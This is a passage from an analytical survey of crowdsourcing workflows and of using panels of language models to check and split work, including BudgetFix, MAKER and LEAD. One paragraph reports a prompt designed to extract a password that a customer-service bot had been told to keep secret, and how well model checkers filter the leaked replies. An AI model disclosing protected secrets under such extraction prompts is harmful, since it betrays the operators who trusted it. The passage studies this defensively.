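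These low costs depend on keeping the same workers. New workers spent several days studying a guide and had to pass a quiz. Reviewers then checked every task they did for four weeks. More than half of the roughly 300 workers had worked there for at least two and a half years. A requester with a few hundred short tasks can't spread the cost of training over so much work and would probably do better with a panel of strangers.

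### Errors that checkers don't see

Several checkers can miss the same error. Bernstein and colleagues wrote "introduce" instead of "introducing" in a paper, and eight authors, six reviewers and Word's grammar checker all missed it. Crowdproof's workers later found it, which suggests that people looking for mistakes in a single paragraph may see errors that people reading for content miss.

A test with one checker can fail to reveal such blind spots. Suppose that 5% of drafts have a convincing flaw, and checkers accept these 90% of the time, just like good drafts. Another 25% have more obvious flaws, and checkers accept 6% of them. A checker still accepts 20% of bad drafts on average, and 91% of the drafts one checker accepts are still good. But a majority vote of three checkers raises this to only 93%, instead of the 96% expected if every bad draft had the same 20% chance of being accepted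 by each checker. Adding more checkers barely helps. Even if they removed every obviously flawed draft, 5 of every 75 accepted drafts would have the convincing flaw.

A requester can detect this problem by giving the same drafts to many checkers in a pilot. If the checkers make independent errors and all bad drafts are equally easy to spot, the approval rates of bad drafts should cluster around 20%. If nearly everyone approves a few of the bad drafts, a larger panel probably won't help much. But somebody has to know which drafts are bad, and the pilot will count a bad draft as good if it fools this person too.

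### Models that check models

In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, Watts and Sokol (2026) have one language model write an answer and n copies of a model judge it independently. The program keeps the answer if at least k copies approve. Otherwise, the first model tries again. The method is much like a control group, and its cost and failure rate follow the same formulas as in the arithmetic above, with n and k adjustable.

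In one test, GPT-4o-mini solved a math problem, and a scripted user then insisted on a plausible wrong answer. The model's final answer was wrong 62 times out of 100. Checkers, also GPT-4o-mini, approved 73% of the right answers and 21% of the wrong ones. Each check cost 29% as much as an answer. With six checkers, wrong answers fell to 15.6% of those accepted, at 6.6 times the cost of a single unchecked answer. A majority vote between right and wrong answers would have increased the error rate, because most of the answers were wrong.

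The forecasts for this test were accurate, but probably for a different threshold from the one stated. Watts and Sokol say they required four approvals out of six and their simpler formula predicted a failure rate of 15.5%. The formula gives 15.5% for three approvals. For four, it gives under 4%, at nearly nine times the cost of one answer. The program also accepted 42% of the answers, which fits a threshold of three approvals much better than a threshold of four.

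In the second test, a customer-service bot running on GPT-3.5 had to keep a password secret despite a prompt designed to extract it. Without checks, it revealed the password in 11 of 50 replies. With six checkers, 3.2% of the accepted replies were unsafe. A check cost 1.4 times as much as a reply, so each accepted reply cost about 11 times as much as an unchecked one. That may be acceptable for a password, but a requester would first want to see whether a cheaper checker, or an ordinary program that searches replies for the password, would be enough.

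Watts and Sokol estimated the cost of reducing errors through further checking. Their estimate depended heavily on whether they accounted for some wrong answers being more convincing than others. When they assumed that all wrong answers in the math test were equally easy to spot, each tenfold reduction in the failure rate added 3.8 times the cost of one answer. When they used the measured approval rate of each sampled answer instead, each tenfold reduction added 9.9 times the cost of one answer.

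Extrapolating the second estimate gives a failure rate of one in a trillion at about 109 times the cost of one answer. But the estimate comes from a small sample of answers, and the lowest measured failure rate was 3.2%. A convincing wrong answer that the model gives once in 10,000 attempts would almost certainly be missing from the sample.

They proved that more checking can make failures as rare as the requester likes if at least one good answer has a higher approval rate than every bad one. They acknowledge that nobody can fully guarantee this condition when the number of possible answers is huge. If it fails, requiring nearly unanimous approval from a large panel can make matters worse, because the answers most likely to pass are those that checkers find most convincing. For example, if checkers approve good answers 90% of the time and one kind of bad answer 95% of the time, requiring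 approval from all ten checkers lets through 35% of the good answers and 60% of the bad ones.

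## Dividing a budget between stages

A requester with a fixed budget has to decide how much to spend on each stage. In Find-Fix-Verify, money spent on more checkers can't be spent on finding mistakes. Each stage also affects the cost of the next, because the number of outputs it passes on determines how many tasks the next stage needs.

### How fan-out multiplies the cost

Each suspected mistake needs several fixes, and each different fix may need several checks. Suppose ten workers each mark one place in a sentence, and the program keeps every place with at least two marks. Up to five places can pass. If all five do, and five people each write a different fix for every place, there are 25 fixes. Five checkers for each fix make 125 checks. At 6 cents per mark, 8 cents per fix and 4 cents per check, the sentence costs $7.60, of which $5.00 is for checking. If all ten workers had marked the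 same place and all five correctors had written the same fix, it would have cost $1.20.

Dropping weak candidates early avoids most of this cost but risks dropping the real mistake. Suppose 60% of workers mark the one real mistake in a sentence and 40% mark an unusual word that is actually correct. Each place that passes costs another 80 cents, for five fixes and for five checks of each of two different versions. These are the results with ten finders:

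| Places that pass | Average cost | Chance of dropping the real mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Any place with at least two marks | $2.16 | 0.2% |
| The leader and any place within two marks of it | $1.85 | 5.5% |
| Only the leader (ties broken at random) | $1.40 | 26.7% |

Keeping only the leader saves 76 cents, but even if 72 cents of that went to twelve more finders, the program would still drop the real mistake 17% of the time. It is better to send both places to the correctors and let them report that one needs no change, although they will sometimes be wrong too.

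### BudgetFix

Tran-Thanh, Huynh and colleagues (2014), in *BudgetFix*, describe a program that decides how many tasks to buy at each stage and which candidates to pass on. Their model has exactly one mistake per sentence, and correctors can answer that a place needs no fix. It makes three assumptions:

- Finders mark the real mistake more often than any other single place.
- Correctors write a fix more than half of the time if the place is the real mistake, and answer "no fix" more than half of the time if it isn't.
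- Checkers approve the right fix more than half of the time and a wrong fix less than half of the time.

Together, these assumptions rule out the systematic errors that voting can't remove. The first is fairly mild, since an error needs only 20% of the marks if no other place gets as many. But it would fail for "The café closes early on Monday's" if more people marked the accent in "café" than the apostrophe.

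After the Find stage, the program keeps every place whose share of the marks is within ε of the largest share, where ε is a tolerance, not an error rate. The middle row of the table uses this rule with ten finders and ε = 0.2.

The correctors then work in elimination rounds. In each round, the program requests the same number of fixes for every remaining place and drops the place with the lowest score. With three places and a limit of 15 tasks, it requests three fixes for each, drops one place, and requests two more for each of the other two, for a total of 13. A place's score is the share of its responses, including the finders' marks, that treat it as a mistake. A place with four marks and two real fixes out of three requests scores 6/7. Counting the marks makes good use of answers already paid for, but it also raises the score of a correct place that many finders marked as a mistake.

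When one place remains, checkers choose among its fixes in the same way. If all the correctors wrote the same fix, the program accepts it without a check. This saves money, but a mistake shared by all the correctors goes into the final text.

### What the guarantee is worth

Tran-Thanh and colleagues prove that with N finders, the real mistake passes the first stage with probability at least

1 − 2exp(−Nε²/2).

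The idea is that if every place's share of the marks is within ε/2 of its long-run value, the real mistake can't be more than ε behind the leader. The formula bounds the chance of a larger deviation. For the four tolerances that they tested, it gives these values:

| Tolerance ε | Guaranteed chance of passing with 10 finders | Finders needed for a 95% guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | None (the formula gives −90%) | 738 |
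| 0.2 | None (−64%) | 185 |
| 0.5 | 43% | 30 |
| 1.0 | 98.7% | 8 |

At 6 cents each, 738 finders would cost over $44 per sentence. With ten finders, the only strong guarantee is for ε = 1, where the program keeps every place anyone marked and so filters nothing. The actual chances are much better than the formula implies. In the two-place example, the real mistake passes 94.5% of the time with ε = 0.2.

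The guarantee for the elimination rounds, by contrast, is stronger than its assumptions justify. For two places and nine fix tasks, the formula puts the chance of keeping the wrong place at no more than 3%. But the assumptions allow correctors to write a fix 51% of the time at the real mistake and 49% of the time at the other place. In that case, if the finders' marks were tied, choosing between the places based on four answers for each would be little better than tossing a coin. A correct bound has to depend on how well workers can tell the candidate places apart, which the requester usually doesn't know beforehand.

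### The test on 97 sentences

Tran-Thanh and colleagues planted one mistake in each of 100 sentences from children's stories, computer science textbooks and research articles. The mistakes were extra letters, missing letters and grammatical errors. They later removed three ambiguous sentences. They paid Mechanical Turk workers the 6, 8 and 4 cents used above. The paper doesn't report how many workers took part.

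The baseline followed Soylent's rules, with ten workers to find errors, five to correct each place that passed, and five to check each distinct fix. It corrected 86 of the 97 sentences (88.7%) at an average cost of $1.40.

BudgetFix was tested with 163 combinations of budget, tolerance and limits on the number of candidates. In 124 of these, its accuracy was within the margin of error of the baseline's, and the average saving was 32%. This average includes settings that corrected up to seven fewer sentences than the baseline. Among settings that corrected exactly 86 sentences, the average saving was 16%. The other 39 settings were significantly less accurate, usually because they allowed only two to four finders or correctors.

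One setting with the same accuracy and the same ten finders cost $1.08, or 23% less. It averaged 4.2 fixes per sentence instead of 6.1, and 3.6 checks instead of 7.6, which cut the cost of each of these two later stages by about 16 cents.

The baseline's fan-out was already small. Its task counts imply that about 1.2 places per sentence passed the first stage and that workers wrote about 1.5 different fixes, compared with maximums of five and 25. Most people correct a missing letter in the same way. Early elimination could save much more on tasks such as shortening text, where nearly every answer is different, but it might also drop more good answers.

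The comparison also favors BudgetFix somewhat. Soylent was designed for paragraphs with several mistakes, so it has to keep several passages, whereas BudgetFix could work on the basis that there was only one mistake. In the original Soylent, each checker also saw all the rewrites of a passage together. With that design, the baseline would have needed about six checks per sentence, and the saving would have been about 20% instead of 23%.

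### Equalizing the benefit of the last dollar

BudgetFix chooses the number of tasks at each stage to minimize its error bound within the available budget. A requester can instead choose the number of tasks to minimize the error estimated from a pilot's measured error rates, which are usually a better guide than the bound.

Let e₁(b₁) be the error that remains from the first stage after spending b₁ on it, and likewise for the others. If errors are rare, the final error of a three-stage workflow is approximately

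e₁(b₁) + e₂(b₂) + e₃(b₃),

and the three amounts have to add up to the budget. Suppose the last dollar spent on checking removed one percentage point of error, while another dollar spent on finding would remove three. Moving a dollar from checking to finding would then lower the final error by about two points. Such moves stop helping only when the last dollar removes the same amount of final error in every stage. (This assumes that each additional dollar in a stage helps less than the one before, and that every stage receives some money.)

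Under this rule, some stages can end up less reliable than others. With voting, each halving of a stage's error e costs about the same amount, h, so a little more money removes error at a rate proportional to e/h. The best split makes e/h equal across the stages, so a stage that is more expensive to improve should keep more of the error.

Suppose halving the error costs 60 cents at the Find stage, 30 cents at the Fix stage and 10 cents at the Verify stage. If the total error is allowed to reach 10%, the cheapest division is 6%, 3% and 1%, respectively. Allowing each stage 3.3% would give the same total but cost 29 cents more per sentence.

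Fan-out affects the calculation through h. If two places reach the correctors instead of one, adding a corrector for each place costs 16 cents instead of 8. Additional finders can therefore catch more mistakes and also lower the cost of later stages by sending them fewer false positives. The requester should subtract that saving from the cost of the additional finders before comparing stages.

To estimate these benefits, a requester can collect extra answers on a few pilot jobs with known answers, then repeatedly draw smaller random sets of the collected answers. If eight of twelve marks nearly always lead to the same result as all twelve, the last four finders aren't worth paying for.

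### When omissions can't be undone

The requester should count only the errors that survive to the final output. Suppose later workers remove four-fifths of wrong inclusions but can't recover omissions, as with the Stock Exchange report in the bomb plot study. If halving either type of error costs the same, the best split leaves later workers with five wrong inclusions for every omission.

This favors spending more on early stages and sending doubtful candidates on to later ones. With a fixed budget, a doubtful candidate is worth sending on if processing it would correct more mistakes on average than spending the same money elsewhere. If processing it costs 80 cents, and 80 cents spent on other sentences would correct an average of 0.05 additional mistakes, its chance of leading to a real correction must be above 5%.

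The stage responsible for the most errors isn't necessarily the best place to spend more money. Most of Crowdproof's remaining errors came from its Find stage, but more finders would have helped only if some of them had noticed those errors. If nobody recognizes a mistake, adding finders doesn't help, and the requester should change the task or spend the money elsewhere.

### Estimating difficulty first

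The same rule applies to dividing a budget between jobs. *Bayes-Optimal Effort Allocation in Crowdsourcing* (2015) observes that if the budget is large relative to the difficulty of the tasks, harder tasks should get more workers so that quality is uniform.

A requester with a small budget may have to leave the hardest tasks until later. Collecting three answers to a yes/no question instead of one reduces the error rate by 9.6 percentage points if workers are 80% accurate on that question, 7.2 points if they are 90% accurate, and only 4.8 points if they are 60% accurate. A requester who can afford only two more answers should therefore buy them for the question of medium difficulty. Once the easier questions are nearly always answered correctly, most of the remaining money should go to the hard ones.

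The requester usually doesn't know which tasks are hard. Budgeteer, which Tran-Thanh, Huynh and colleagues introduced in *Crowdsourcing Complex Workflows under Budget Constraints* (2015), spends a little money to find out. Three workers look for the mistake in each sentence. If they all mark the same place, Budgeteer pays for three fixes, and if those agree, it pays for three checks and then spends nothing more on that sentence.

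The program divides the rest of the budget among the other sentences. It treats a sentence as harder if workers suggested more places or more fixes. With k places and l fixes, the sentence's share grows roughly in proportion to k² ln k + l² ln l, so going from two places to four multiplies the first term by eight. The program then splits each sentence's money between the stages and runs elimination rounds much as BudgetFix does.

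The test used 100 sentences from children's stories, textbooks, research articles and the terms and conditions of online shops, again with one planted mistake in each. Tran-Thanh and colleagues collected more answers than any method needed, and ran each method 100 times on random selections of those answers. They don't give the number of workers here either.

| Method | Cost per sentence | Sentences corrected |
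|---|---|---|
| Soylent's rules | $1.38 | 84.4% |
| BudgetFix, best settings | $0.71 | 85.1% |
| Budgeteer | $0.75 | 85.3% |

Budgeteer's reported saving of 45% is relative to Soylent. Budgeteer cost slightly more than BudgetFix did with its best settings, but finding those settings requires a pilot with known answers, while Budgeteer needs only a total budget. BudgetFix's accuracy fell to 73% with a slightly different tolerance and limit on the number of places.

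The 45% figure is hard to reconcile with the task counts in the same paper. At the stated prices, the average counts for Soylent's rules do come to $1.38, but BudgetFix's come to about $0.96 and Budgeteer's to about $1.17, only 15% less than Soylent's. The averages may leave out sentences that never reached a given stage, which would explain at least part of the difference, but the paper doesn't say whether they do.

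The first three answers predicted a sentence's difficulty better than the type of text did. In its first phase, Budgeteer finished 45% of the sentences from textbooks, 39% of those from children's stories and 28% of those from terms and conditions. Even a long legal sentence is easy to correct if its spelling mistake is obvious. However, three workers can agree on the wrong place, and the program would then treat a hard sentence as easy.

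Accuracy improved less with each increase in budget. Budgeteer spent more of the additional money on the hardest sentences, including several that no worker had corrected properly. By the rule above, a requester should have stopped paying for those several, but the program had no way to recognize them.

### Deciding as the answers arrive

In *Cost and Quality Assurance in Crowdsourcing Workflows*, Hélouët, Miklos and Singh (2021) study workflows in which each stage attaches yes/no labels to a set of records and passes the records on. Their example is SPIPOLL, a survey of pollinating insects. Workers discard blurred photographs and classify the rest, and experts handle only those too difficult for the crowd.

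One study compared three ways of spending a fixed budget. A static program gives every task the same number of workers. A synchronous program buys more answers for doubtful records and waits until the whole stage is reliable enough before starting the next. An asynchronous program also buys more answers for doubtful records, but sends each record to the next stage as soon as its label is reliable enough.

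They varied the workflow, the data, the difficulty of the tasks, the workers' expertise and the method of combining answers. Buying answers as needed saved money in every case. In *Cost and Quality in Crowdsourcing Workflows*, published the same year, they report that it also improved accuracy on a benchmark.

They were more surprised that the synchronous method was generally more efficient than the asynchronous one. Waiting may help because the program can compare all the records in a stage before deciding which need more answers, while a program that sends records on immediately has already spent some of the money on later stages. The extended abstract doesn't give the size of either difference, so a requester can't tell from it how much they would gain by waiting for the slowest records.

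Other programs decide after each answer whether another is worth paying for. In *POMDP-based control of workflows for crowdsourcing* (2013), Dai, Lin and colleagues built such controllers from a model of workers' skill and task difficulty. In their experiments, the controller for repeated improvement cut costs by 30% compared with the best known alternatives.

If workers can also propose new tasks, the requester doesn't know how many tasks the budget has to cover. In *Efficient crowdsourcing of crowd-generated microtasks*, Hotaling and Bagrow (2020) have the program forecast whether a new task would cost less to complete than the existing ones, and ask for new proposals only if it would. They found that this improved accuracy on both real and artificial data. But cheap tasks aren't always useful, and in a workflow such as Turkomatic's, an expensive subtask may be essential to the final result.

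## Deciding how finely to split the work

Before dividing a budget between steps, a requester has to decide how large the steps should be. Small steps are easier to do correctly, and their answers are short enough to compare. But there are more of them, each needs its own instructions and adds waiting time, and each worker sees less of the whole job.

### The cheapest size for a step

Suppose a job consists of 100 yes/no decisions, and workers get each one right 99% of the time. One worker who makes all 100 decisions will get them all right 37% of the time, and so will 100 workers who make one decision each. Splitting the job doesn't make it more reliable by itself, but it lets the requester take votes on smaller pieces.

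Suppose the requester collects answers to each task until two match completely. The table gives the average cost for tasks of different sizes, in multiples of the price of one decision. The last column is for the case where reading a task's instructions takes as much work as five decisions.

| Decisions per task | Answers collected | Cost if instructions are free | Cost if instructions equal five decisions |
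|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 202 | 202 | 1,212 |
| 10 | 22 | 221 | 332 |
| 20 | 12 | 245 | 306 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 546 | 574 |

If errors are independent, the whole job is right about 97% of the time in every row. The smallest tasks are cheapest if instructions cost nothing, because one mistake in a task of a hundred decisions prevents a match even when the other 99 are correct. Once instructions have a realistic cost, the smallest tasks are by far the most expensive.

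In general, if each decision has an error rate of ε and the instructions cost as much as h decisions, the cheapest task size m roughly satisfies m(m + h) = h/ε. Here that is 20 decisions, but it would be 68 if workers made a tenth as many mistakes and 5 if they made ten times as many. More accurate workers should therefore get larger tasks.

This calculation assumes that people make each decision equally well whatever the size of the task, and that they can make it without seeing the other decisions. Neither is always true. In the bomb plot study, workers who saw one report at a time rejected reports that made sense only when read with others. A good place to split a job is therefore where little information has to pass between the pieces.

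### Smaller tasks for people

Cheng, Teevan and colleagues, in *Break It Down* (2015), tested whether people work better on small pieces. They gave 110 crowd workers one of three kinds of task, each in a whole version and a split version:

- **Arithmetic:** adding up ten prices on a receipt, or adding one price at a time to a running total.
- **Sorting:** putting seven lines of numbers in order by how many odd numbers each contained, or comparing two lines at a time.
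- **Transcription:** typing out 30 seconds of an audiobook, or typing out five short segments of it.

People made fewer errors with the split versions of all three tasks. In Cheng and colleagues' statistical model of the results, splitting reduced the chance of a wrong receipt total from about 10% to 5%. That estimate is uncertain on its own, but the effect across the three tasks was clear. An average of 77% of participants said the split version was easier.

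Splitting made the arithmetic and sorting slower. Cheng and colleagues report that adding up the receipt took about 42 seconds longer in pieces, although the difference in their model is 19 seconds, on top of about 55 for the whole task. This was partly because people had to type a running total after every price. Typing the totals may also explain the better results, since people didn't have to keep the sum in their heads.

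Transcription took about as long with the split recording as with the whole one. People who received the whole recording paused it several times anyway, so splitting it mostly imposed a method people already used.

For the receipt, a requester could instead buy whole answers until one total has two more votes than any other. If people are right 90% of the time, this takes about 2.4 answers, or roughly 135 seconds of work, and the chosen total is wrong at most about 1% of the time. A single split answer takes less work, 75 to 100 seconds, but is wrong about 5% of the time.

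Cheng and colleagues also interrupted some tasks eight times with simple arithmetic problems. The interruptions seemed to slow people down on whole tasks but not on split ones, though the evidence for this difference was weak. They didn't affect the number of errors.

The study doesn't measure one drawback of splitting work between people, because the same person did all the pieces of a task. If one worker adds up the first four prices and another adds the fifth, the second has to trust the running total without having seen how it was reached. The tasks were also easy to split, and Cheng and colleagues note that many complex tasks have no obvious structure of this kind.

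Giving one person several pieces in a row can save some of the overhead. In *Chain Reactions* (2016), Cai, Iqbal and Teevan studied sequences of small writing tasks and found that people completed simple ones faster after another task of the same type. But a careless worker then affects several steps, so the requester should have different people vote on each step.

### When the plan has to change

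Splitting a job in advance also fixes the plan. Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein (2018) argue in *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* that crowdsourcing workflows constrain complex work for this reason. According to 1cademy's notes on the study, *Implications for Future Design (How Crowdsourcing Workflows Constrain Complex Work)* (2021), workflows are of limited use when the situation is unpredictable and the goals change as people work, but the structure still matters, so designers have to balance it against flexibility.

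If a worker looking up facts about the airport for the encyclopedia article about a city discovers that the airport closed last year, the article probably needs a different heading, and perhaps a paragraph on what replaced it. Someone writing the whole article would change the outline, but a worker paid a few cents to find one fact can't, and may submit an old fact about the airport because the task is to find one.

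Letting workers change the workflow also creates problems. In *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Lam and colleagues (2023) surveyed 107 papers on crowd workflows and chains of model calls, and report that workflows in which workers create the steps can have poor instructions, errors that spread to later steps, and even endless loops. A requester can limit these risks by giving the uncertain part of a job, such as the outline, to one person as a large task and splitting the rest once the plan is settled.

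### A million moves without an error

A program can call a language model a million times without paying workers a wage or waiting for them to accept tasks, so language models are a good test of how finely work can be split. Meyerson and colleagues used them to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, and allowed no errors. Their system, MAKER, used a separate model call for each answer about each move.

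Each prompt contained the rules, the current position of the disks, the previous move and a strategy. The strategy was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move hadn't involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that didn't involve it. The model answered with its move and the resulting position, both of which went into the next prompt.

The strategy determines every correct move, so Meyerson and colleagues could test models on random moves from the middle of the puzzle before paying for a full run. The error rate hardly changed as they added disks. In two runs of GPT-4.1 mini on 10,000 random moves, no move was wrong both times. This small model had the lowest projected cost of the proprietary models tested, although it had neither the lowest error rate nor the lowest price per token (the unit of text that providers charge for). The openly available gpt-oss-20B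 would have cost even less, but the service that ran it was less reliable.

Meyerson and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 mini and collected answers for each move until one answer had appeared three more times than any other. The program discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, including any position in which a disk was missing or appeared twice. About one in a thousand short answers was wrong, compared with about one in ten of those longer than about 700 tokens. In one long answer, the model misread which disks it could move and then looped until it reached the token limit.

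The run made every move correctly. At an error rate of one in a thousand, taking a single answer per move would have had essentially no chance of doing so. If errors were independent, requiring a lead of two votes would have worked about 35% of the time, and a lead of three 99.9%. The first three votes settled most moves, and the simpler rule of taking the first answer to get three votes would have worked too.

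That reliability took more than three million model answers. Even if every answer had been only 256 tokens long, the length of the shortest one in the first round of voting, the total would have been about 800 million tokens.

### The cost of putting more moves in each call

Meyerson and colleagues also derived how the cost changes if each call covers m moves instead of one. If the puzzle has s moves, the model gets each one right with probability p, writing out one move costs c, and the required lead is k, the expected cost is approximately

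c·s·k/(p^(m−1)·(2p − 1)).

A call gets all m moves right with probability p^m. The most likely wrong answer, which contains one particular mistake, has probability (1 − p)·p^(m−1). The ratio of the second probability to the first is (1 − p)/p for any m, so the right answer has the same relative lead as it would with single moves. But these two answers together account for only a fraction p^(m−1) of the calls. The other calls contain different mistakes and don't affect the vote between the two.

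With a lead of three, this is how many times as much the puzzle would cost as with single moves:

| Moves per call | Error rate of 0.1% per move | 1% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.01 | 1.09 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 1.10 | 2.7 | 34,000 |
| 1,000 | 2.7 | 23,000 | 5 × 10⁴⁵ |

The cost grows exponentially with the number of moves per call, as Meyerson and colleagues emphasize, but the growth is negligible until a call covers so many moves that it will probably contain an error. At the error rate in their experiment, ten moves per call would have cost only 1% more by this formula.

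The formula also leaves out the cost of the instructions, which each call had to repeat. If reading the instructions cost as much as writing out one move, calls of about 31 moves would cost 47% less than calls of one. The extreme split was therefore probably not the cheapest, unless the model becomes less accurate when it writes several moves in a row. That is possible, but the experiment used only single moves, so it didn't test this. The formula also favors long calls by counting only one wrong competitor, when an answer with 100 moves has at least 100 places to go wrong.

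### How far the puzzle resembles other work

The prompt gave MAKER both the strategy for solving the puzzle and the division into moves. Meyerson and colleagues did this to test models' ability to carry out a plan separately from their ability to make one. They also note that models often suggest the same strategy themselves. In a real job, however, most of the difficulty may be finding steps that are small, complete and in the right order.

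They began with multiplication. Some model calls proposed ways to split a product into two simpler problems, others voted on the proposals, and others solved the smallest problems and combined the results. With enough votes, the system always multiplied two five-digit numbers correctly and reached 95% accuracy with six-digit numbers. This is encouraging, but multiplication can be split in well-known ways and its answer is not in dispute.

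A short program can solve the Tower of Hanoi perfectly with very little computation. Meyerson and colleagues reply that they use the puzzle to test reliability, not to obtain its solution. This defense is fair, but it makes the result harder to apply. The steps worth giving to a model are mostly those that nobody can program, and few of these have a single right answer that a program can match exactly.

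The puzzle also avoids the loss of context that hindered the workers in the bomb plot study, because the position of the disks and the previous move are enough to choose the next one.

Models did much worse when they had to write the whole solution themselves. Meyerson and colleagues cite tests by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) in which the leading models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks but failed completely as the number rose. Newer models may get much further. The comparison also partly reflects length, since listing a million moves in one response would take millions of tokens. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) cite a 2025 result by Opus and Lawsen in which the same models could write a program that produced the full solution.

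### A shorter puzzle with a few hard moves

Pushkin and Abbé tested the same extreme split on Checkers Jumping. The player has to swap n red checkers on the left of a row with n blue ones on the right, starting with one empty cell between the two groups. Checkers can only move forward, either by sliding into the empty cell or by jumping into it over one checker of the other color. With 12 checkers on each side, the puzzle takes just 168 moves. The prompt again supplied a strategy that solves it.

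o4-mini, a small reasoning model, solved this puzzle in only 16% of runs, even with a separate vote on every move and a required lead of three. A method that can make a million correct moves in one puzzle thus usually failed within 168 in another.

The errors were spread very unevenly. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini was wrong at most 8% of the time on any move. In Checkers Jumping, it was almost always right on most moves but wrong more than half the time on a few. These were systematic errors, which voting can't remove.

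Most errors were in the new position, not the choice of move. When a long row of identical red checkers gained one more, o4-mini often left one out, while GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue one. These mistakes were also very consistent. In 100 samples of one of its hardest moves, GPT-5.2 gave only two different answers.

Pushkin and Abbé's remedy is Lookahead-Enhanced Atomic Decomposition, or LEAD. For each move, the program does the following:

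1. It collects several single-move answers, usually as many as there are checkers on each side. If they all agree, it accepts the move.
2. If they disagree, the model writes out the next eight moves from the current position. It also does so from the position one move earlier.
3. The program discards any sequence from the earlier position that doesn't begin with the move it has already accepted.
4. Each remaining sequence counts as one vote on the current move, and the program asks for more sequences until one answer leads by three.

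This works because a move can be hard from one starting point and easy from another. With 15 checkers on each side, GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right 50% of the time when that move came first in a sequence, 74% when it came second, and 100% when it came third or fourth. When it came second, the errors seem to have come from the first move, which was also right 74% of the time. LEAD discards sequences with a wrong first move, so nearly all the votes it keeps from the earlier position should be right.

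These are the success rates:

| Model | Checkers per side | Moves | One answer per move | Voting on each move | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
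| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3 | 14 | 224 | 0% | 100% | 84% |
| Qwen3 | 15 | 255 | 0% | 94% | 96% |
| Qwen3 | 16 | 288 | 0% | 0% | 60% |

GPT-5.2's results with voting went from 20% to 100%, then to 0%, and back up to 96% as the puzzle got longer. The product rule can't produce that pattern with a constant error rate. The results depended on whether a puzzle of that size contained a move the model usually got wrong.

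Looking ahead and using a second, earlier starting position both raised the success rate. With 13 checkers on each side, o4-mini's success rate fell from 76% to 28% without looking ahead, and to zero without the earlier position. With 15 checkers, GPT-5.2's fell from 100% to 32% without looking ahead, and to 60% without the earlier position.

LEAD can still accept a wrong move if all the single-move answers agree on it. This would have happened so often with GPT-5.2 on the 17-checker puzzle and Qwen3 on the 16-checker puzzle that Pushkin and Abbé raised the number of initial answers to 70. The results for those two puzzles therefore come from settings adjusted to fit them.

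### Cheaper ways around a hard step

LEAD usually used four to six times as many tokens as voting, and 21 times as many for GPT-5.2 with 17 checkers. Since a program can check a finished solution, a requester could also repeat voting until it succeeds. For o4-mini with 12 checkers, voting would take about 7.9 million tokens per correct solution and LEAD about 10 million. With 13 checkers, voting never succeeded, so repeating it would not have helped.

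A simpler filter, counting the checkers, might have prevented much of the problem. It would have rejected the most common mistakes before the vote, much as MAKER discarded any position that didn't contain every disk exactly once. Pushkin and Abbé doubt that MAKER's filters would catch systematic errors, but their voting method didn't include such a count. With one, many of the hard moves would probably have needed only more attempts, as long as the model sometimes wrote the right position.

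They also suggest numbering the checkers or the cells so that the model doesn't have to copy a long row of identical letters. They haven't tested this, but it would cost almost nothing, and it shows why a requester should read the wrong answers before paying for more answers.

Splitting each move into two steps, choosing the move and working out the new position, wouldn't have helped by itself. When Pushkin and Abbé gave o4-mini the correct move and asked only for the new position, it did about as badly as when it had to do both. A program could work out the position instead, but then the model would no longer be doing the step it did badly.

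Another possibility is to take a vote among different models. The hard moves were mostly different for each model, so this might succeed where repeated answers from one model fail. Pushkin and Abbé propose this but didn't try it either.

### Crowd workflows rebuilt from model calls

Most crowd workflows produce text rather than the exact answers that puzzles have. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues rebuilt three of these workflows with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early chat model, and compared them with a single request to the same model. One sorted a list of items into categories, one shortened text using Soylent's Find-Fix-Verify, and one wrote short stories.

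| Task | Average model calls | Average time | Time for a single request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting into categories | 18,898 | 44 minutes | 24 seconds |
| Shortening a text | 127 | 105 seconds | 9 seconds |
| Writing a story | 2,398 | 24 minutes | 22 seconds |

The category workflow never lost an item, while 84% of the results from single requests left out at least one. Single requests also invented 51 items across 129 results. The workflow's categories were more detailed, but it put items in the wrong category about as often. Nearly 19,000 calls seem excessive for these improvements, since a short program could have listed the missing items and asked the model to add them.

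For shortening, the workflow was better at reaching a target length when the text needed only modest cuts. Because different calls edited different parts, the result sometimes had abrupt transitions, much like Soylent's original output. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also tried describing all three stages in one request, which took 44 seconds. The results were not as good as the workflow's, but were closer to them than to those of a plain request. For many users, the single three-stage request would be the better choice.

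For the stories, 112 of 200 crowd workers preferred the workflow's version overall, a margin that could be due to chance. The workflow won clearly on originality, 137 votes to 63, but lost narrowly on plot, 93 to 107, and some stories repeated a revelation or skipped from one place to another. Each call received only a summary of the story and the scene it was editing, so nothing in the workflow ensured that the scenes fit together.

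Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues often had to make the steps smaller for language models than they had been for people. The original category workflow gave each worker eight items, but GPT-3.5 Turbo tended to suggest categories for several items at once, so the researchers gave it one item at a time. They also split Soylent's editing tasks into separate requests for rewording, merging and deleting.

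Newer models may not need such small steps. Pushkin and Abbé also let models write as many moves as they could before restarting from the latest position. Most models did better with one move per call, but GPT-5.2 did better on the larger boards when allowed to write more. Its hardest moves were easier in the middle of a sequence than at the start, and one move per call puts every move at the start. A requester who replaces the model in a workflow should therefore retest larger steps, including some the old model couldn't do.

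## Judging whether amplification can be made reliable enough

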